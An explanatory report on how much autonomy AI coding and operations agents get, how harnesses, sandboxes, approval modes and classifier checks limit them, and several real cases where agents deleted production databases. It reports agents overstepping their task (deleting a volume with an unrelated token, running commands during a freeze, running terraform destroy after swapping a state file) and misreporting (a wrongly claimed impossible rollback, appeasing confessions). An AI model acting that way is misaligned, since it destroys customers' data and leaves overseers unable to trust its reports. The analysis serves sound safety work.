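# AI agents in software development: autonomy, the business cost of their errors, and how companies limit it

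## How agents write, release and run software

In software development, an AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out actions for it, such as opening files, changing code, running commands or calling a cloud service. Earlier programming assistants completed the line a developer was typing, while an agent takes a task in plain words and works on it for minutes or hours. Companies use agents to write software and to maintain it once customers depend on it. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving each step. It matters to a business because the commands that repair a system can also delete its data or take it offline.

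For example, a fictional booking service with five staff handles appointments for 200 hair salons. It keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records the history of every file. The salons' real appointments are in the production database. Production means the live systems and data that customers and staff depend on. A second database, which holds made-up appointments, is part of staging, a copy of production that the company uses for a last test before release. Both databases run in one account with a cloud provider, which rents out the servers.

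### The agent loop

A salon complains that two customers are booked for the same ten o'clock slot, and a developer passes the complaint to an agent and asks for a fix. The agent then works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes this loop for Codex, the company's coding agent.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and its permissions, and the developer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

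To fix the double booking, the model first requests a search for the code that saves an appointment. The search returns three file names, and the model requests the contents of one. The code in that file checks whether a slot is free and then saves the booking in a separate operation, so two customers who click at the same moment can both pass the check. The model requests an edit and then a test run, in which one test fails. The error text is added to the prompt, the next edit corrects the error, and the loop ends with a short message to the developer that the bug is fixed.

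The model only produces text, and the harness runs the commands it requests. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can therefore stop a command before it runs. The model's information about the company using it is limited to what is in the prompt. If no file or command output in the prompt shows that a database address belongs to production, the model lacks that information.

A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, since one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin explains that when the conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A warning that the developer typed early in the task may then reach the model only in condensed form.

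A harness's limits do not necessarily cover every tool. In January 2026 the Codex sandbox, an isolated space that restricts which files and networks a program can reach, applied only to the tool that runs shell commands. Tools that a user connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services, had to enforce their own limits. If the booking service's developer connects a database tool that way, the sandbox around the shell does not restrict it. By November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) included an example of using a separate command to put an MCP server inside a sandbox too.

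### From an edit to the customers

The agent makes its edit on a branch, a separate version of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises Codex users to work this way and to commit often, which means saving points in the code's history, so that they can undo an agent's work in small pieces. The fix for the double booking changes the code and adds a database rule that forbids two appointments with the same stylist at the same time. Developers call a change to a database's structure a migration.

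The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version that shows every changed line. Copilot, the agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, can do all of these steps. It works in its own cloud environment, checks its changes with the project's tests and linter (a program that flags suspect code), and pushes the result to the repository, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026).

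Many projects run further automated checks, called workflows, on GitHub's servers. These workflows may have access to secret keys, so GitHub treats Copilot like a stranger contributing to an open-source project and holds the workflows until a person approves them, which slows the work. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that removes this wait and left them to weigh the risk.

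A colleague reviews the change next. GitHub tells reviewers to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly, and if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count. In a company of five, that may leave one or two people able to judge the code. Agents can also review a change, including one written by another agent, before any person reads it. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes how to have Codex review pull requests on demand or automatically. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an operations agent that checks whether a proposed change would break access rules, alarms or data flows in production.

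Deployment puts the merged code into production. The booking service deploys to staging first, and the migration succeeds there because the made-up appointments contain no duplicates. The production database does contain duplicates, which the salon had complained about. They violate the new rule, so the migration stops with an error, and somebody has to decide which of two customers keeps the appointment. A quick way to clear the error is to delete the extra rows. At many companies a merge starts deployment automatically, so approving the pull request is the last human decision before the change affects customers.

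### Keeping the service running

Operations work begins after deployment. Monitoring programs track the live service and raise an alert when pages slow down or bookings fail, often outside working hours. An engineer then has to compare measurements from several systems, trace which services depend on which, and form a theory of the cause. AWS says this work routinely takes hours.

Cloud companies now sell agents for this. AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) groups related alarms, looks for the cause in logs, code and recent deployments, and recommends a fix. AWS's examples include undoing a recent code change that overloads a database and raising a limit that heavy traffic has exceeded. Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud is Azure SRE Agent ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, another name for this kind of work). It can take any action that Azure's command-line tool offers.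 Microsoft says it may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

A fix of this sort usually skips the branch and pull request that the double-booking change went through. A restart affects the live service immediately, and customers who are halfway through a booking will notice.

### Environments, credentials, infrastructure as code and backups

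An environment is a complete set of running software with the data and settings it needs. Developers write and try code in a development environment, where a mistake should not affect customers, then move it to staging, a test copy of the service, and then to production, the live service. The same commands generally work in all three. In Microsoft's illustration of its agent, the live service is named `app-service-prod` and the test copy `app-service-staging`, so one wrong word in a restart command could disrupt the service for customers instead of harmlessly restarting the test copy.

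A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The booking service's database checks whether a credential is valid and what it permits, but not whether a developer or an agent sent the command, or what they meant by it. The rule of least privilege therefore limits a user or program to the access its current task needs. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex applies one form of this rule. It makes the secrets users configure available during environment setup, then removes them before the agent starts work.

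Somebody also has to create the servers and databases. They can do this by clicking through the cloud provider's website, which AWS calls "ClickOps", but that leaves no file describing what exists. With infrastructure as code, the company keeps such a description in its repository, and a tool such as Terraform compares it with what is running and creates, alters or destroys resources until the two match. Colleagues can review an infrastructure change like any other code change. But the command `terraform destroy` removes everything the configuration manages, which may include the booking service's production database.

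A backup is a copy of data from a particular moment. If the booking service copies its database at 3 a.m. every day and someone deletes the appointments table at 3 p.m., restoring the backup brings back the table without the last twelve hours of bookings. Some cloud services also offer soft delete, which lets the customer undo a deletion for a set time.

### Four steps of autonomy

The main tools let a user move between levels of autonomy, sometimes with one key press, so the steps below describe ways of working more than products. The steps also combine what an agent can technically do with when it must ask first, although vendors treat these separately. OpenAI makes this distinction for Codex, and Microsoft uses permissions to control which resources its agent can reach and run modes to control whether it asks before acting.

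When an agent only **suggests code**, a person decides what to do with its proposals. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but it normally can't make edits until the developer approves the plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The booking service's developer could open the plan for the double-booking fix, delete the migration and approve the rest. Codex has a read-only mode for the same purpose, which OpenAI recommends for folders without version control, where edits are hard to undo. Both tools can do far more than suggest code, and in late 2026 people mostly use these modes for unfamiliar code or to start a large job.

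**Acting with approval of each step.** The agent does the work but stops at an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse its next action. A developer may answer perhaps dozens of these requests in an afternoon, such as "run the migration on the staging database". Until recently, Claude Code started in this mode by default. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced an alternative, that nobody could start a large task and walk away if the agent asked about every file write and command. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation still listed Manual, the mode that asks before most actions, as the default for Enterprise plans and for customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds. OpenAI's Codex asks less often. In its "Ask for approval" mode, it edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval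 to use the internet or go outside that folder.

**Running unattended in a sandbox.** A person sets the task and the boundaries, leaves the agent to work, and reviews the result afterwards. On a developer's own machine, the operating system can enforce the boundaries. According to OpenAI, it launches each Codex command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them. Alternatively, the agent can run on a provider's servers. Codex's cloud version runs in containers, which are sealed-off environments on OpenAI's servers, with internet access off by default while the agent works. Copilot's agent works behind a firewall on GitHub's servers and returns a draft pull request. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, recommends it for well-defined tasks of low to medium complexity. A sandbox suits the booking service because an agent can break its copy of the code overnight without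 affecting the salons, provided the sandbox contains no production credentials.

Claude Code's auto mode fits this step badly. It runs without routine prompts, but Anthropic does not require a sandbox for it and describes one as extra protection. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic insists on a container or similar isolation only when someone turns off both the prompts and the classifier. Codex has an optional counterpart, Auto-review, but OpenAI uses it only for actions that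 would otherwise have needed a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Auto-review therefore works alongside a sandbox, while auto mode may rely on the classifier alone.

**Changing production.** By default, most coding agents don't change production systems without permission. Anthropic's auto mode has a classifier that blocks production deployments, migrations and `terraform destroy` unless the user has clearly authorised them, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. But users can change the defaults. Codex has a full-access option with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI marks as dangerous. If an agent runs with that option on a laptop that holds the key to the booking service's production database, nothing in Codex itself would keep it out of the database.

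Operations agents are built to work on production systems, and the two big vendors differ in how much they leave to a person. The AWS agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and runs nothing until someone approves. The customer also sets which actions it may take in each account. Azure SRE Agent has a comparable Review mode, in which an administrator can, for instance, approve or deny a restart of the live service that would cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. This approval step covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent could email all 200 salons without approval, based on its own reasoning and the customer's standing instructions, unless the company had added a separate check.

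In Azure's Autonomous mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards, so a person only writes the instructions beforehand and reads the report. Microsoft advises using Review mode for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before loosening anything. But each new incident response plan or scheduled task defaults to Autonomous, which overrides the agent-wide default of Review. If the booking service's plan for production outages keeps this default, its agent will restart the live service without asking anyone, provided it has the necessary permissions.

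## Why more autonomy changes the cost of an error

An operations agent that can restart the booking service's live system without asking may be right almost every time. The cost of its errors depends on how many actions it takes, how likely each one is to be wrong, how likely a check is to catch a wrong action before it runs, how much the agent's credential lets it access, and how long it takes someone to notice the damage. More autonomy usually changes several of these at once.

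### Five factors

With more autonomy, the number of actions tends to grow fastest. A developer fixing the double booking by hand might type thirty commands in an afternoon, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request and keep working overnight.

The chance that an action is wrong depends partly on the model and partly on how much the request leaves unspecified. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask commands that destroy data. A developer who types "clean the folder" has particular files in mind, but the agent has to infer which ones.

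An approval prompt, a classifier, a failing test or a colleague's review can catch an error before it does harm. Autonomy affects this factor most directly, because a developer who turns off approval prompts removes the human check from every step. The amount of protection lost depends on how carefully the person was reading the prompts.

The worst damage an agent can do depends on what its credentials let it access. Engineers call everything that one action or credential can damage its blast radius. An agent with a key to only the booking service's staging database can at worst destroy made-up appointments, but one with a key to the whole cloud account can also delete the production database and any backups stored with it.

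Many errors do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. Suppose an agent's edit silently drops one booking in ten. A developer who is watching may catch the error after the salons have lost only a handful of appointments. If the agent deploys the edit on Friday night with no one watching, customers whose bookings were lost may turn up at 200 salons all through Saturday.

### The expected number of harmful actions

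A short formula shows how most of these factors combine:

Expected harmful irreversible actions per day = N × q × p × (1 − c)

The expected number of uncaught irreversible errors per day is N × q × p × (1 − c). Here N is the number of actions a day, q is the share of those actions that are irreversible (no later action can fully undo their effects), p is the chance that an irreversible action is wrong, and c is the chance that a check catches the error in time. Multiplying this number by the average loss per error gives the expected cost per day. Broad credentials and slow discovery raise the average loss per error but not the number of errors.

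As an illustration, suppose the booking service's agent takes 500 actions a day. Let q be 0.8%, the share that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated for tool calls through its public interface, which gives four irreversible actions a day. Assume that one in 1,000 of those is wrong and that nothing catches it, so c is 0. Then:

500 × 0.008 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.004

At that rate, one agent would take a harmful irreversible action every 250 days. A company running 100 such agents would expect one every 2.5 days. A check that stopped nine in ten of these errors would lengthen the interval to 25 days. The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show how an error rate too low for one developer to notice can become a routine problem for a large company.

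An agent's error rate on irreversible actions may differ a lot from its overall rate, so p also has to be chosen carefully. Extra checks or training aimed at deletions could lower the rate. But mistakes can add irreversible actions that a correct run would not contain, such as unnecessary deletions, so errors may be more common among irreversible actions than among the agent's actions overall.

### Errors that arrive together

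Harmful actions that average one every 2.5 days may not be spread evenly. If all 100 agents run the same model and read the same outdated page, which still lists the production database as a test system, they may all make the same mistake on the same morning. If that happens once every 250 days, the average is still one harmful action every 2.5 days. A hundred deletions in one morning would overwhelm a team of engineers that can repair one every few days.

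In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files for a handful of users who ran it with full access and no sandbox, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that stores the location of a user's personal folder, and wiped the folder instead. OpenAI described the problem as extremely rare.

Shared errors also weaken checks. If one agent reviews another's work, a wrong action goes through only when both are wrong. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, consider two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong in 4% of cases if the errors are independent, and in 20% if they are fully shared, in which case the second judgement adds nothing.

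The paper then measures how far copies of one model share errors in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. The models read a record of the opening rounds and inferred which of two hint conventions each player was using. GPT-5.4-mini misread players who had received a hint 32% of the time, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 misread them 11% of the time. Three copies all misread the same player 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors were independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. The stronger model resolved many of the doubtful cases but still had blind spots, which all its copies share. Hanabi is very different from reviewing a database migration, and people share errors too, though the paper finds a milder pattern in them. Still, a company that uses a reviewing agent's accuracy as c in the formula will probably overestimate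 its protection if the reviewer runs the same model as the agent it checks.

Using a different model for the review helps somewhat. In the Hanabi test, teams of different Claude models failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5, even though the models were individually less accurate. But models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. When one model graded another, it also marked mistakes they shared as correct.

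Adding more reviewers has the same limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 3% of the questions in a hard set were answered wrong by every model in a group. The average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.5%, although the paper cautions that this simple measure exaggerates the gap.

Expected cost also hides rare, large losses, even if every error is independent. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost $200 each, perhaps for a wrong email and an apology, and the hundredth deletes production data and costs $500,000. The average loss is then about $5,200, and the single agent in the example causes about $21 a day in expected damage. But nearly every day costs nothing, and a rare one costs half a million dollars, which a business with five staff may not survive. With one agent, that day comes once in 25,000 days on average, and with 100 agents, once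 in 250. Anthropic similarly warns that its own reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

### When autonomy lowers the risk

Under the same formula, more autonomy can also lower the expected cost. If q and c stay the same, this happens whenever p shrinks by a larger factor than the growth in the number of actions multiplied by the growth in the average loss. Say a better model takes 2,000 actions a day instead of 500 but errs once in 5,000 irreversible actions instead of once in 1,000. The expected number of harmful actions drops from 0.004 to 0.0032 a day. If the company then gives the model a broader credential, and this doubles the average loss, the expected cost is 60% higher than at the start. Autonomy may also shorten the time until someone learns of a fault, because an agent can watch the live service all night.

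There is some evidence that developers can lower p. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. On OpenAI's test of destructive actions, the avoidance rate rose from 66% to 76% to 88% over successive Codex models. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the gain but noted that a 12% failure rate was still a concern. The test deliberately creates conflicts, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

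The improvement has not been steady. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although such cases remained rare. By September, GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI. Flags are only a rough proxy for p, but these results suggest that a company should not count on a lower error rate each time it upgrades. Even if the error rate halved, an agent that took four times as many actions would still make twice as many errors on average.

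*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy, and that larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order, which can change the outcome in database work. An agent that copies the appointments table before deleting duplicates can restore rows it deleted by mistake, but a copy made after the deletion won't contain them.

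### Two failures without AI agents

One objection is that software and tired engineers were breaking production systems long before agents existed. Amazon made a similar argument about an outage in its own cloud, saying any tool could have caused it. We can test the objection against two older failures that have detailed first-hand accounts.

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 an error in its automated order router cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the regulator's findings on the causes, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

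In the days before, a technician had installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server set off Power Peg, which kept sending them out long after they had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

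Knight had chances to stop it. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff then saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the router, so trading continued. While engineers searched for the fault in the live system, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

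The errors arrived together because all 4 million trades came from one missed server and the mistaken attempt to repair it. The regulator said that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". It also said that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

In 2017, GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, lost data because an engineer typed a command on the wrong server. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how engineers spent the evening trying to repair the standby copy of their main database, which had fallen behind under heavy load. The repair needed an empty data folder on the standby server. At about 23:30 UTC, after several failed attempts, one engineer deleted the folder on the main server, thinking it was the standby. The servers'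 names differed by one digit. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

GitLab then discovered that it had no usable daily backup. Its backup program was too old for the database and failed with an error each time it ran, and the receiving mail system rejected the emails that should have warned staff. GitLab had also left disk snapshots switched off for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. It had to restore from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a staging test about six hours before the deletion. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost the database changes made between the copy and the deletion, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, but not the customers' code, which it stored separately.

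The two cases are almost opposites on the five factors. Knight's router took millions of actions while staff struggled to understand them. GitLab's engineer took one and recognised the mistake almost at once, but this barely helped because the backups had failed. In both cases, a single mistake could reach the systems the business depended on, and there was no check to stop it.

The objection is largely right about causes. Unchecked deployments, ineffective limits and untested backups all predate agents, and they would make an agent's mistake just as expensive. The objection is less convincing about how often errors happen. Staff hours limit how often a tired engineer types a dangerous command late at night. Knight's router had no such limit, but it could only send orders. A coding agent with a shell and a broad credential comes close to both the router's speed and the engineer's range of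 commands.

### Railway's argument

An AI agent deleted a customer's production database through the programming interface of Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. Afterward, Abdelwahab argued in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that agents differ in kind from the engineers the interface was built for. A person running a command knows why, he writes, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that agents often don't recognize that production matters more than staging, and tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help.

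Railway had an interest in emphasizing the agent's role, since its interface made such deletions immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to cancel them. Abdelwahab acknowledges this, and the older failures support only some of his contrasts. GitLab's engineer did stop and ask colleagues for help. But that engineer also knew what a main database was and still deleted it, and Knight's engineers made things worse while trying to fix them, as Abdelwahab says agents do.

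The gap between instruction and action is harder to see in the GitLab and Knight cases. GitLab's engineer meant to empty a folder but picked the wrong machine, and Knight's technician was supposed to update eight servers but updated seven. Each made a mistake while carrying out a sensible step. By Abdelwahab's account, the agent on Railway chose a step nobody had asked for when it decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable way to fix an unrelated problem.

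An experiment by Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gives this part of the argument some support. They gave four agent products harmless tasks that the agents could complete without overstepping. One task was to tidy a folder that contained an old-looking file, `.env.old`, with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted it along with the rubbish. In paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of tests when the researchers removed only that passage.

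These rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in everyday work, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do damage. They also did not give the tasks to people, some of whom might have deleted `.env.old` too. But the rates differed greatly between agent products, even with the same underlying model. OpenHands, which is built to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

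## Reported cases of data loss at small companies

In that experiment, the agents deleted files from made-up projects. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents also deleted live data at three small companies, and in each case the person using the agent described the accident publicly. The accounts are detailed enough to trace each error from the original task to the recovery. They need checking against other sources where any exist, because someone who has just lost a database may be angry with a supplier and may not know all the facts.

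### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for subscription software companies, was testing it and posting about the results. The business magazine Fortune used his posts and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, to reconstruct the accidental data loss.

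The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent ran commands on the live database anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune doesn't report which commands it ran or which credential it used, but Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, so it evidently already had access to the live database. The freeze must have been little more than an instruction, because a technical lock would have blocked the commands.

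The agent's error is harder to identify. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. An agent that finds no records where it expects some might treat the database as unused or broken, and a reset as harmless. This is a guess that only a log of the commands and their results could confirm.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would also have challenged the agent's report that it had deleted the database, and would have found it wrong. Masad, however, accepted that the agent had deleted data, so there is some doubt about how much it deleted. Fortune mentions no customers harmed by the accident. Masad said Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production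 databases.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed his course platform for DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. The platform held the students' work.

The trouble began on 26 February 2026, when Grigorev was using Claude Code to move an unrelated website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform instead of creating a separate one. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it.

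Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it has created. Without that file, it can't identify those resources, even while they are running. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so when the agent ran Terraform at about 10 p.m., Terraform started to build the existing systems a second time. Grigorev saw that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

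Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list of the resources it managed now included the live course platform.

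The agent then wrote that it couldn't complete the deletions that way and would run `terraform destroy`, since removing the resources through Terraform, which had created them, would be "cleaner and simpler". This would have been sound if the state file had still listed only the duplicates. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run. His timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips Terraform's usual confirmation step. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the database, its network, the servers and the load balancers, along with all the automated snapshots that served as backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

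The agent used the AWS access it needed for the cleanup, and that access also covered production. Nobody had stolen or misplaced a credential. Grigorev was watching the agent, so the case is also evidence against relying on a person to approve each step. Earlier that evening he had caught a mistake by noticing the length of a list, but he missed the next one because the agent's message was reasonable in itself and didn't mention the changed state file.

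AWS's event log recorded a backup at 2 a.m. the previous night, but Grigorev couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan to get an answer within the hour, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS's support staff confirmed that the request was to delete the database and every snapshot. They then found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table contained 1,943,200 rows.

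Students in the final modules of the current data engineering course had no access to the platform for most of a day. Grigorev had begun planning how to finish the course if the data never came back. He writes that for the older courses, the loss would have been permanent. He calls the incident his own fault, and his account includes good advice he ignored, which makes it more trustworthy than most. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

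### PocketOS, April 2026

The Railway customer in Abdelwahab's post was PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to handle bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on the social network X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views in its first days.

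The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password it was using did not match what the system expected. According to Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where a database keeps its files. Deleting the volume required a Railway token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services.

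The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The identifier is a string of letters and digits beginning `3d2c42fb`, so a person reading the command could not have used it to tell whether the volume belonged to staging or production. The volume held the production database. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and Crane says it took nine seconds.

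The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

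Press reports, including Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), said the outage lasted more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, that figure is how long PocketOS had waited since the deletion without a clear answer from Railway about recovery. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. According to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), the missing three months of data were recovered on the Sunday. The rental firms therefore lacked their recent bookings for about two days.

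Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Crane confirms the 30 minutes. He had also alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of discovering the loss, and he quotes Cooper's startled reply. Most of the damage to customers thus came from the wait before a half-hour repair, which fell on a weekend. (Crane's post is a little unfair here. It quotes Cooper's reply and later complains that Cooper had not responded in public.)

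Crane wrote that Railway had given no warning of how much the token could do, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to pick. Railway's *Public API Reference* listed a narrower kind months before the deletion. Crane was therefore wrong that every token was all-powerful, but right that an ordinary user could easily end up with one far too powerful for the job.

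Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about whether the deletion had destroyed the backups. Crane said it had, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Railway had warned in its documentation before the accident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off site whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab's account fits the recovery better, but a customer who read the documentation after losing a volume would have concluded, as Crane did, that the backups no longer existed.

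The recovery also depended on what the agent had deleted. In a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user responsible for the database of a children's science business in Canada asked for the same kind of recovery. A command had deleted tables inside the database but left the volume in place. A reply called the two cases very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of whole volumes. If the Cursor agent had found a database password instead of a Railway token and emptied the tables, PocketOS might not have got its bookings back.

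Crane blamed Cursor as well and pointed out that PocketOS had used a leading model with safety rules in the project's configuration. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about its part in the accident, so the public account of what the agent did before the deletion comes almost entirely from Crane.

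### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this answer, which made the story famous, as a written confession, with the agent "on the record". The year before, Replit's agent had similarly called its deletion a catastrophic failure on its part.

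These texts are poor evidence of why the agents acted. When Crane asked the question, the harness sent the model a prompt that would have included the rules, a record of the deletion and an angry demand for an explanation. The model generated a reply to suit that prompt, much as it would generate code to suit a request, and did not need to examine what had produced the earlier command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes the same point and adds that AI agents tend to appease their users. A furious customer might expect a long apology that lists every broken rule.

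Parts of the confessions are also doubtful. The only safety rule that the PocketOS agent quoted in full forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history, unless the user asks for them. The agent wrote that deleting a cloud volume is worse, but that isn't a git command, so the agent had not strictly broken the rule it quoted. Nobody can check whether Replit's agent had "panicked", as it claimed, and there is little reason to trust the claim because the agent was wrong about whether the data was recoverable, which Lemkin could check.

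The guess about staging may still be correct, since the agent was working in staging and the volume turned out to hold production data. But the evidence for it is the sequence of commands, not the agent's answer to Crane. The message from Grigorev's agent about `terraform destroy` is better evidence, because the agent wrote it before running the command and without being asked for an excuse. That message is also generated text and may not reflect what led the model to the command, but it gave Grigorev a chance to object before the deletion.

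Crane argued that a system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives its model, is only advice, and that the systems that carry out a deletion have to enforce the limit. Replit's freeze supports this, because the database still accepted the commands despite Lemkin's very clear instruction.

### Three later cases

Later reports describe other ways an agent can mistake live data for disposable data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a Reddit post from July 2026 for the Russian security site SecurityLab. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties before replaying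 the project's migrations. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding it from outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including the users and their reviews, and two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not contain them. The developer of this personal project could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. The command would be easy to approve by mistake, since "diff" normally means a harmless comparison. A filter that looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

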